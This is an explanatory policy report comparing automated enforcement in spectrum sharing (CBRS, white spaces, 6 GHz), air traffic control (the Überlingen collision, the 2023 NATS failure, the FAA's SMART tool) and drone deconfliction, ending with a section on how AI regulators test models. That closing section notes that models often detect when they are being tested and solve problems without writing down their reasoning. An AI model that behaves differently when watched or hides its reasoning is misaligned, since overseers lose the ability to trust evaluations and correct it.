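The FCC approves companies to run access systems for five years at a time and lets them charge reasonable fees, much as in the arrangement for drone traffic services. Competition was supposed to give users a choice, but Google, one of six approved operators, is closing its system on 10 June 2027. Michael Calabrese, who worked with Google on the original CBRS proposal, told Neenan that the company probably always knew the business would not be very profitable.

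Federated Wireless already had about 85% of the market in June 2026, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). The company has warned Google's customers that a last-minute rush to switch could interrupt their service. Federated hopes to win those customers, but the risk is real, because a transmitter without an access system must stop transmitting.

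This concentration makes the safe default more dangerous. If Federated's system failed, its customers' permissions to transmit would expire within minutes near the coast and within about six hours elsewhere, stopping most transmissions in the band. The Navy would be safe, but farms, factories and rural households would lose their connections at the same time.

### Three other ways to share

CBRS combines sensors, databases and frequent check-ins. Regulators have also tried simpler designs, each of which leaves out something that CBRS has.

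**TV white spaces** are television channels that no local station uses. From about 2010 the FCC let wireless devices operate on them after reporting their location to a database, which returned a list of free channels. The database needed no sensors because television stations don't move, but it could not verify the locations that devices reported. In 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters, which represents the stations, complained to the FCC that many entries had placeholder names and false locations. A device listed in the wrong town could receive permission to use a channel that people nearby were watching. The FCC later required fixed devices to determine their own location instead of relying on what an installer typed in, but CBRS still accepts coordinates from professional installers.

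In parts of the 5 GHz band, Wi-Fi equipment must detect radar for itself. It listens for 60 seconds before using a channel, leaves within 10 seconds if it detects radar, and stays away for 30 minutes. This requires no database or internet connection, so no central system can fail, but the regulator also has no list of devices and no way to switch one off.

The weakness became clear after interference began appearing in 2009 on weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds. Investigators traced much of it to internet providers' outdoor equipment. Some operators had turned off radar detection or set the equipment for a country with different rules. The FCC fined operators and later tightened its requirements for preventing such software changes. A provider gains a usable channel by disabling detection, while the airport bears the risk, so it is unwise to rely on the device's owner to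 protect the radar.

In the 6 GHz band, the main incumbents are fixed microwave links, such as those that carry data between towers. The FCC's licence records list their locations, so the databases need no coastal sensors. A standard-power Wi-Fi access point reports its position to an automated frequency coordination system at least once a day and receives a list of channels and power limits. Lower-power indoor equipment needs no permission. Unlike a CBRS access system, the coordinator checks each access point separately without adding up their signals. This makes it simpler, but protection for the incumbents depends on a safety margin large enough to absorb the combined interference.

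The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band*, a 2026 proposal, would let the coordination systems factor in signal loss through a building's walls when they set limits for certain access points. Indoor devices could then use more power or more channels. As with the 2024 changes to CBRS, a more realistic calculation would make room for more users, provided the devices are actually indoors.

### Catching devices that break the rules

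An access system can deny or withdraw permission to transmit, but it controls only equipment designed to follow its instructions. The FCC therefore requires manufacturers to have each model certified and to protect its software against tampering. A certified device may contact only approved access systems, which must reject any device whose identification number is not on the FCC's list.

These checks do not stop someone who never registers, because an access system cannot switch off a transmitter it has never been in contact with, just as TD Bank's software could not flag payments that never reached it. A registered device with altered software is also hard to catch, because it can report that it has stopped while it continues to transmit. Base stations must measure and report interference when an access system requests it. A rise in noise may reveal a problem, but it does not identify the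 source.

FCC field agents still have to find the source themselves, driving around with direction-finding equipment until they locate the transmitter. They then establish who is responsible for it. Before the agency imposes a fine, it must tell the owner what it believes happened and consider the reply. If the device is registered, the FCC can also order the access systems to cut it off, and they must comply. An unregistered device keeps transmitting until someone turns it off, and the access systems leave its signal out of their calculations in the meantime.

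## Air traffic control for crewed aircraft

In air traffic control, people still give most of the orders, whereas in the CBRS band software decides who may transmit. Software plans the traffic before take-off and warns controllers of conflicts. In the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, a cockpit computer's commands to pilots take priority over the controller's. In 2002 two jets collided over southern Germany after a controller and a cockpit computer gave one crew opposite commands. In 2023 a single flight plan caused Britain's flight-plan processing system and its backup to shut down, disrupting the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

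Air traffic controllers tell pilots what route and height to fly, and a safety regulator oversees the controllers' work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both jobs. In Britain, a company called NATS directs traffic and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) oversees NATS. Because controllers direct traffic rather than regulate it, air traffic control is a weaker guide to automated enforcement than market surveillance is. It is more useful for showing how people and machines can share control when there is no time for discussion.

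### From the flight plan to the cockpit alarm

Protection against collisions starts hours before take-off. Flow planners compare the expected traffic with what each airport and block of airspace can handle, and delay departures if the traffic would exceed that capacity. Once an aircraft is flying, controllers keep it a minimum distance from others. At the Zurich control centre in 2002, this distance was normally 5 nautical miles (about 9 km), unless the aircraft were safely separated by height.

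A ground computer also follows the radar tracks and raises an alarm if two aircraft are about to come too close. The last layer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is in the aircraft and works independently of all ground equipment, so it can still help when the other layers have failed.

| Layer | How far ahead it works | What it produces | Must anyone obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
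| Flow planning | Hours or more | Recommended routes and times; departure slots | Recommendations are advice, but slots are binding |
| Controller | Minutes | Instructions to pilots | Yes, except in emergencies or when TCAS commands otherwise |
| Ground conflict alert | About two minutes (Zurich, 2002) | A warning to the controller | No, the controller decides what to do |
| TCAS traffic advisory | 20 to 48 seconds | A warning to the pilots | No, pilots look for the other aircraft but keep to their instructions |
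| TCAS resolution advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | A command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Yes, unless obeying would be unsafe |

The word "advisory" in the last row is misleading. According to an FAA booklet on TCAS, pilots should respond to a resolution advisory immediately, and a crew that doesn't respond is in effect taking over responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft. The standard procedure is still for the pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, and the software assumes that they will start within five seconds.

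The FAA, as regulator, made TCAS compulsory. In 1986 an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California, and Congress responded by requiring the equipment. The FAA's 1989 rule covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, and an extension gave airlines until the end of 1993 to comply.

### How TCAS measures danger

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, devices that reply with information such as altitude. It works out the distance from the time each reply takes, and the closing speed from the change in distance between replies. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest:

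time in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots (nautical miles per hour) have 10 ÷ 900 of an hour, or 40 seconds, before they meet.

What happens at 40 seconds depends on their altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, where airliners usually cruise, the traffic advisory comes at 48 seconds and the resolution advisory at 35. The pilots there would already have heard the first warning, when they were 12 nautical miles apart, and would receive a command five seconds later, at 8.75 nautical miles. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the limits are 40 and 25 seconds, so the first warning would just be sounding.

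The limits are shorter at low altitude because aircraft near airports routinely fly closer together. Longer limits would give pilots more time but also more false alarms. Manufacturers built working collision-avoidance systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would produce too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports and that crews would stop trusting them. Market surveillance involves the same compromise, but a pilot has only seconds to decide whether an alert is real.

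Time alone is a poor measure when two aircraft converge slowly. If they are 1 nautical mile apart and closing at 36 knots, the formula gives a comfortable 100 seconds, but a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude is 1.1 nautical miles. A similar test for height prevents alarms about an aircraft that will pass well above or below. TCAS issues an advisory only if both the horizontal and vertical tests indicate danger.

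### Agreeing on opposite manoeuvres

A command to climb doesn't help if the other aircraft climbs too. When TCAS detects a threat, it calculates how far apart the two aircraft would be if its own climbed or descended. It generally chooses the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the unit that chooses a direction first sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite direction. It repeats this message every second while the advisory lasts. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. The unit with the higher identification number then reverses its choice. Pilots and controllers play no part in this exchange.

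FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on accurate altitude reports. It also depends on pilots following its instructions, which one of the crews at Überlingen did not do.

### The collision at Überlingen

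On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona while a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots flew from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet in airspace controlled from Zurich, on paths that crossed near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The fullest account of the collision is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

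Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers that night, which left the remaining controller without the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know the alert was unavailable, and nothing on the screen indicated it. The work also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault.

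A delayed Airbus then needed help to land at Friedrichshafen. The controller had to guide it from a second workstation on another frequency, and spent several minutes trying to telephone the airport. Meanwhile, a conflict alert went off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, more than two minutes before the collision. Staff there called Zurich 11 times but could not get through. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

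| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
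| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had descended, because the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS commands accurately.

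The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller, who had spoken first and mentioned the other aircraft. They were already starting to descend when TCAS told them to climb. The co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left. The crew had trained on TCAS, but not in a simulator, because the simulators lacked the equipment.

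The crew's written guidance was also inconsistent. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, yet the airline's rules prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. BFU blamed the accident on the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent, but also on the contradictory international rules on TCAS and the staffing in Zurich.

### Deciding which command wins

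In October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. ICAO now instructs pilots to do this unless it would endanger the aircraft. US rules also forbid controllers to contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it. The controller is then not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until the manoeuvre is over and normal separation has returned.

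There are good reasons to prefer TCAS here, even though a controller can see more of the traffic. TCAS coordinates both aircraft and updates its calculation about once a second. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, and in that time the Boeing and the Tupolev closed by about 2.4 nautical miles. A controller using that picture could not reliably manage the last half-minute of an encounter.

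A clear order of priority doesn't help if the controller doesn't know about the advisory. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the controller was talking to the Tupolev on the same frequency. Part of their report then overlapped with a call from the Airbus at the other workstation. The BFU recommended developing a system that would send advisories directly to controllers' screens. TCAS can transmit this information to the ground, but in 2004 controllers in many places still had no way to receive it.

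The software changed more slowly than the rules. The version on both aircraft could reverse a command if circumstances changed, but not reliably when two aircraft were close in height and both climbing or both descending. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, the corrected software would have reversed the commands in time, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had complied.

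Improved reversal logic became part of the TCAS standard in June 2008, almost six years after the collision. The FAA expected the first units to enter service in 2010 or 2011 and older versions to remain in use. The new standard also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". Some pilots had misunderstood the old command and changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

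### The flight plan that stopped Britain's system

Failures in upstream software, such as flight-planning systems, are less likely to cause a collision but can affect far more people. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that prepares flight plans for NATS controllers failed. The UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed an outside panel to investigate, which published its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

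An airline's flight plan lists the waypoints, or named positions, along its route. Eurocontrol adds more waypoints and sends the plan to the countries on the route. The NATS system finds where the aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace, and passes the part of the plan between those points to controllers.

A valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure. The system found the plan's entry point into UK airspace, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system matched the two codes, which placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

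The software treated this impossible result as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected so that controllers would not receive the data. The backup then took over and processed the same plan. It had its own power supply and was in a separate room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it failed in the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

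More than 3,000 waypoints around the world have duplicate codes, and NATS had foreseen the problem. In its design document, it told the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, to allow for them, but the programmers did not implement this and testing did not reveal the omission. The system had since processed more than 15 million flight plans, none with this combination of waypoints.

Restarting the system did not help, because the queue that supplied it kept each plan until the system had processed it. The Paris flight's plan stayed at the front and caused another shutdown each time. An engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS waited more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

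### Typing in the plans by hand

In the meantime, staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software handled around 800 at busy times. Controllers had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed route, speed or height. Staff therefore concentrated on updating flights that were already in the air.

To keep traffic within that capacity, NATS and Eurocontrol imposed binding limits on departures. They allowed 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so aircraft from farther away kept arriving.

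The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. In that respect, shutting down was a success, much like switching off CBRS transmitters when a radar sensor fails. But the disruption was severe. According to Aviation News Online, about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

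NATS estimated that manual entry would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to provide 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months. The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of that staffing, so even if the extra staff prevented all of the disruption, they would save money only if such failures happened more than once every seven to nine years. NATS also warned that manual entry on this scale would introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that the extra staffing was not justified, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

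A backup with different software might have kept running. NATS uses different software in its backups for the most safety-critical equipment, such as radar and radio, but said that a second flight-plan system would cost too much to develop and test. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have stopped the backup from receiving a plan that had already shut down the main system. This would have been a much smaller change than writing a second system. NATS has since added a filter to block the combination of waypoints that caused the failure.

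### The FAA's new planning tool

The FAA is adding AI to flow planning. In June 2026 it chose Air Space Intelligence, a start-up, over the larger companies Palantir and Thales, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026). The contract, worth $875 million over 12 years, covers a replacement for the FAA's existing flow-management system and an additional tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART).

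SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather and airport capacity. It predicts where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway, and recommends different routes or departure times. For example, if it predicts that thunderstorms will halve an airport's capacity at 5 p.m., it could recommend that some flights leave later, so that they wait at the gate instead of circling near the storm.

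These recommendations are advisory. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The tool does not manage drone traffic, for which the FAA has a separate programme (McNabb, 2026, *FAA Modernizes Airspace Management as Demand Grows Across Aviation Sectors*).

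SMART's advice can still become binding. According to the FAA press release *MODERN SKIES* (2026), managers at the agency's national command centre will use the new flow-management system, which includes SMART, to adjust flight schedules and routes. If a manager accepts a recommendation and orders a flight to wait, the airline has to comply. If automation bias leads managers to defer to SMART, it could make the decisions in practice, although its formal role would still be advisory.

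SMART's advice may also be harder to check if it changes often. Before the FAA awarded the contract, the magazine FLYING described the tool as meant only for long-term planning and prediction. According to the FAA's fact sheet, SMART will also update its recommendations throughout the day as conditions change, which leaves managers less time to examine each one.

The FAA has introduced SMART quickly. On 21 September, Graham (2026), in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*, reported that Washington-area airports were the first to use it. Lawmakers who were worried about testing and oversight sought to pause its use there. By 12 November, the tool covered all 22 centres that control US flights between airports (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Other critics told NPR that it would not solve the bigger problems in air traffic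 control (Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

No official audit of SMART appears to have been published yet, so the claims that it will cut delays and ease controllers' workload rest mainly on statements from the FAA and its contractor. An audit could compare delays on similar days with and without the tool, and count how often managers reject its recommendations. It should also test what happens when one of the 200 data streams is wrong, since even a valid flight plan was enough to stop the British system. The FAA is poorly placed to do this alone because it both operates SMART and regulates aviation safety. In Britain, the regulator did not run the system and could appoint outsiders to examine it.

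## Drone traffic: automated services that keep flights apart

The FAA directs airliners itself, but for delivery drones, private companies run software that compares planned flights before take-off and changes those that would come too close. This process is called strategic deconfliction. In early 2026, two competing companies made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace near Dallas without a conflict between their plans. But the software can only compare flights whose operators share their plans, and the FAA depends heavily on the companies' own records to judge how well it works.

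### Why controllers cannot direct the drones

Delivery drones in the United States generally fly below 400 feet, where the FAA mostly provides no traffic control. Controllers direct aircraft by talking to their pilots, but a delivery drone has no pilot on board and may land within minutes of takeoff.

Today's drone traffic would not overwhelm air traffic controllers. *Scaling up drone operations*, an article from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, puts it at around 5,000 flights a day. If each flight took two minutes of a controller's time, the total would be 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. But the FAA expects the United States to have 1.18 million commercial drones by 2029, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). If each flew once a day, handling the flights would take about 4,900 shifts.

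Controllers would also have trouble seeing the drones. Most airliners broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, but the FAA generally bars small drones from doing so, partly because their signals could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use.

The FAA therefore sets the rules and leaves the coordination to operators. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes a network of automated systems that exchange data directly. An operator can hire a company to provide the service or run its own software. The regulator approves the private systems, as in the CBRS radio band.

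### A flight plan made of blocks

The services follow F3548-21, a technical standard published by ASTM International. Because wind and navigation errors push a drone off its route, the standard represents a planned flight as a series of blocks, each covering an area on the ground, a range of heights and a period of time. Operators size the blocks according to how accurately their drones fly.

Two blocks conflict only if they overlap in area, height and time. For times, the test is

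later of the two start times < earlier of the two end times

and the test for heights is the same, with the lower and upper limits in place of the start and end.

Suppose a pharmacy has already filed a plan for a delivery when a restaurant plans one that crosses the same street. (The details are invented.)

| Block above the street | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 150–250 feet | 12:03:00–12:05:00 |
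| Restaurant, first plan | 200–300 feet | 12:04:00–12:05:30 |
| Restaurant, revised plan | 200–300 feet | 12:05:30–12:07:00 |

Each service stores its own flight plans, and the services share an index that records only which of them has flights in which area. The restaurant's service searches the index, finds that the pharmacy's service has a flight nearby, and requests the plan from that service. It then compares the blocks. They overlap between 200 and 250 feet for the minute after 12:04, so the restaurant must change its plan. Its drone could fly higher or take another street, but the restaurant's software delays the flight by 90 seconds instead.

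The pharmacy might change its plan while the restaurant's software is working this out, so each version of a plan has its own code, which other services can get only from the service that holds the plan. When the restaurant's service registers the new plan, it must supply the current code for every nearby flight. If a code is missing or out of date, the index rejects the plan, and the restaurant's service must fetch the latest details and try again. This stops two services from approving conflicting flights at the same time.

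The method depends on every service responding. If one goes down, the standard lets the others assign the lowest priority to any of its flights that have not yet taken off, and plan around those flights less strictly. But the FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), a checklist for approving services, lists this provision as not applicable because the US network does not mark services as down. An outage at one company could therefore keep others out of the airspace it had reserved.

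### When a drone leaves its block

Suppose a headwind slows the pharmacy's drone and it crosses the street at 12:05:40. Its block has expired and the restaurant's has begun, so the two drones could collide even though their plans didn't overlap.

The ASTM standard provides for real-time monitoring to deal with this. A service that finds a drone outside its block marks the flight as "nonconforming" and sends the drone's possible location to other services so that they can warn their operators. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes tests that used six companies' services and ended in April 2023. The report concluded that the standard should support this monitoring across several services, but that the monitoring needed to be tried in everyday operations.

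The FAA's 2024 checklist did not require real-time monitoring, because no service was providing it. A US government paper, ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), still listed it as a future addition in September 2025. Instead, services check an operator's recent flights to see whether its drones stayed in their blocks often enough, and notify the operator if they did not. This can reveal that the blocks are too small, but it comes too late to warn the restaurant's drone.

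Larger blocks make it easier for a drone to stay inside but leave less room for others. If every flight reserves the street crossing for two minutes, at most 30 an hour can use it at the same height. Adding a minute to each end of the reservation cuts this to 15. Smith reports in *FAA Part 146* that people at an industry summit worried that if monitoring flagged every tiny deviation, operators might enlarge their blocks just to avoid the alerts.

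### The Dallas trials

In 2023 the drone industry asked the FAA to put these services into use, starting in North Texas. According to CANSO, the project began with four service providers and has grown to about 15 companies. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) counts 17 as of January 2026, including drone operators. Summit participants reported nearly 2,000 flights a day in 2025. CANSO later reported 5,000 flights a day and a total of 500,000 in the first five months of 2026, but both figures seem to cover the whole country. CANSO's article relies largely on the head of drone traffic management at Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

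The most detailed results come from Wing and a competitor, Flytrex, which published them in June 2026. In January and February, the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, Wing's base was only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, typically for more than 10 hours. Their combined daily flights more than tripled between January and February, and they reported no conflicts between plans.

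The result shows that software from competing companies could coordinate a growing number of real deliveries. But the system is designed to reject conflicting plans, so zero conflicts mainly shows that it worked as designed. The companies did not say how many first attempts overlapped, how long replanning delayed deliveries, how often drones left their blocks or how close they came to each other. Without a comparison with similar flights that did not use the software, it is impossible to say how many collisions it prevented, if any. The results do not cover encounters with aircraft that did not share their plans.

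The trial was also too small to measure the risk of rare accidents. If an event never happens in n independent flights, the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. Even if none of the 8,000 flights ended in a collision, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700, or almost two collisions a day at 5,000 flights a day. CANSO does not give a collision count, but if all 500,000 flights it counted were free of collisions, the limit would fall to about 1 in 167,000, or roughly one collision a month at the same level of traffic.

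### How the FAA approves a service

According to Zoldi's *Approving UTM Services*, a company that wants to join the network first signs a data-sharing agreement and then has a set period, such as 60 days, to pass automated tests. The testing software simulates flights in a test version of the network and checks whether the company's service handles them correctly. It also tests services in pairs to make sure that one company's new release will not disrupt another's system. Faulty updates can cause large losses, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

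Jessica Brightman, an FAA manager, told Zoldi's panel that the tests set a clear requirement because "you pass the test or you don't". They also save the agency work, because it can apply the same tests to every company. But passing shows only that the software follows the standard in the situations tested. Britain's flight-plan system had also passed its tests before it failed in 2023.

FAA staff then review the company's documents and test report. Some items on their checklist require test data, but for others, such as how a service handles priority flights, the FAA accepts the company's own declaration. According to the checklist, staff do not expect detailed test results.

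If the review goes well, the FAA issues a letter of acceptance. Wing and Zipline, another delivery company, received the first letters for strategic deconfliction in July 2024, followed by DroneUp and ANRA Technologies that October. A letter lets a drone operator cite the service as a safety measure when asking the FAA for permission to fly beyond the operator's sight, but it does not certify the service for general use. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) notes that the letters apply to specific waivers. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights by December 2025, many for operators that don't use these services.

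### The rules proposed in 2025

In August 2025 the FAA proposed two sets of rules to replace much of this case-by-case approval. One, Part 108, would cover drones flying beyond their operators' sight. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the agency could issue quickly, while those with larger fleets or heavier, faster drones would need a certificate and face closer oversight. Operators would have to use strategic deconfliction over populated areas.

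Under Part 146, the FAA would certify each company that provides traffic services and then authorise each of its services separately, so a company approved for deconfliction could not automatically sell another safety service. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, covers the requirements for safety management, cybersecurity and software updates. Operators could provide their own services if they met the same requirements.

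The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on the most disputed section, which covers right of way. White House review of the final rule began on 10 July, and the legal deadline is 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule was still under review on 3 December. Until the FAA issues it, operators must keep applying for waivers or exemptions.

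Europe wrote its rules before it had much drone traffic. Under its system, U-space, national authorities designate areas where drones must use certified traffic services. Crewed aircraft that enter these areas without air traffic control must broadcast their position electronically, which reduces the risk of collisions with drones. The American services leave that risk to other equipment. But the EU's aviation safety agency did not certify its first service provider, ANRA, until 2025, and CANSO reports that Europe still has no designated U-space. Under a proposal called "U-Space Light", operators could use automated risk maps while the full networks develop. Wing's head of drone traffic management blames Europe's top-down approach for the delay. Wing benefits from the American approach, but Europe does have less drone traffic than the United States.

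### Aircraft that share no plan

Strategic deconfliction keeps participating drones away from one another. Most operators with waivers rely on receiving ADS-B signals to avoid crewed aircraft. But many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and helicopters that fly low do not have to broadcast these signals, and some police and military aircraft may turn them off.

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would instead give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in some controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-duster pilots, says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Pilots cannot give way to a drone they have not seen.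 When an advisory committee recommended such a rule, the FAA also told GAO that some of these aircraft might not be able to give way.

The FAA's solution is for pilots to carry a cheap portable beacon, which would preserve their right of way. Most of the people GAO interviewed supported the idea, but some pilots do not want to be tracked. Government tests in 2024 also found that the signal from a portable device could weaken depending on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built.

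Groups representing private pilots want drones to carry a second means of detection, such as cameras or microphones, or to use ground radar. Drone companies object that the extra weight would make drones do more damage in a collision. Cameras can also mistake birds for aircraft, and microphones pick up wind and traffic. Even an imperfect second sensor could help, though, by detecting an aircraft that does not broadcast its position, and it would still work if someone jammed the GPS signals that ADS-B depends on.

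The software also cannot control drones that file no flight plan, just as it cannot control unregistered transmitters in CBRS. The FAA forecast almost 1.9 million recreational drones for 2025, and hobbyists who keep their drones within sight do not have to file a plan with these services. Many drones broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but a study described by GAO found that some devices that met FAA standards were detectable at only a fraction of the distance of others.

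### Who gets the airspace

When two flights have equal priority, the first to file keeps its slot. A large company could therefore gain an advantage by planning early or reserving bigger blocks than it needs, while police and fire services cannot plan emergency flights in advance. Smaller operators also worry about depending on a few expensive providers.

Smith reports the industry's reply that competition should keep prices down and that the companies have already shown they can give urgent public-safety flights priority. The FAA says that the framework ensures fair access. But giving urgent flights priority doesn't help a small delivery firm whose flights have the same priority as Wing's. To check whether access is fair, the FAA could require services to publish how often each operator had to replan and how much airspace it reserved per flight.

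### Companies that help write their own rules

The companies in the network also govern it. Each service provider that signs the agreement has representatives on its operational and technical committees, and the FAA and NASA attend as observers. The services adopted an industry standard and use shared, open-source software to test compliance. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* notes that the proposed rules also largely leave the technical details to companies and future standards.

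Supporters point out that the companies understand the software best and that a collision would hurt all of them. The FAA still decides which services to accept, and it says in its 2025 proposal that the trials showed industry could govern many aspects of the system effectively. That is plausible for preventing collisions between the companies' own drones, because they share an interest in avoiding them. It is less reassuring about access for newcomers or the safety of private pilots, because people outside the committees would suffer much of the harm from a bad decision. The companies also needed the FAA's approval to expand during the trials, which gave them a strong reason to behave well.

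The FAA has limited information to check the services' work. Under its 2024 checklist, they must keep their data for at least 45 days and hand it over within three business days of a request. That should be quick enough to investigate a known accident, but the agency has to know about an incident before it can request the data. If neither operator reports a near miss between two drones, there may be no passenger or pilot to complain.

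The checklist calls for a way for the FAA to monitor or test each service. In the 2022–23 field test, the FAA also tried querying past flight data and using software to match drones' Remote ID signals with their plans. With regular use of that software, the FAA could find drones that strayed from their blocks or had no plan, without waiting for a service to report them. The software relies on signals from the drones themselves, so finding a drone that transmits nothing would require radar, cameras or people on the ground.

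## AI regulators: how they test and monitor models today

Like the FAA with drone services, AI regulators depend heavily on information from the companies they oversee. They use software mostly to test models, often before release, and leave developers to monitor the models in use. The European Union can now compel developers to provide information and access, while government testing bodies in Britain and the United States rely on cooperation. These authorities deal with only a few leading developers, so for now they are limited more by a lack of access, expertise and time than by the number of cases. Test results are becoming harder to trust, because models often detect that they are being tested and increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

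### What each authority can do

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this group. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

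Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the EU AI Office can use in sequence. It can first demand documents, such as a developer's reports on its own models. If these are not enough, or if a panel of 60 independent experts formally warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access.

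The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a first tool of choice, and expects to continue or intensify them now that it has stronger powers. It also plans to send more information requests to developers that have not signed its voluntary code of practice, such as Meta, than to those that have. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

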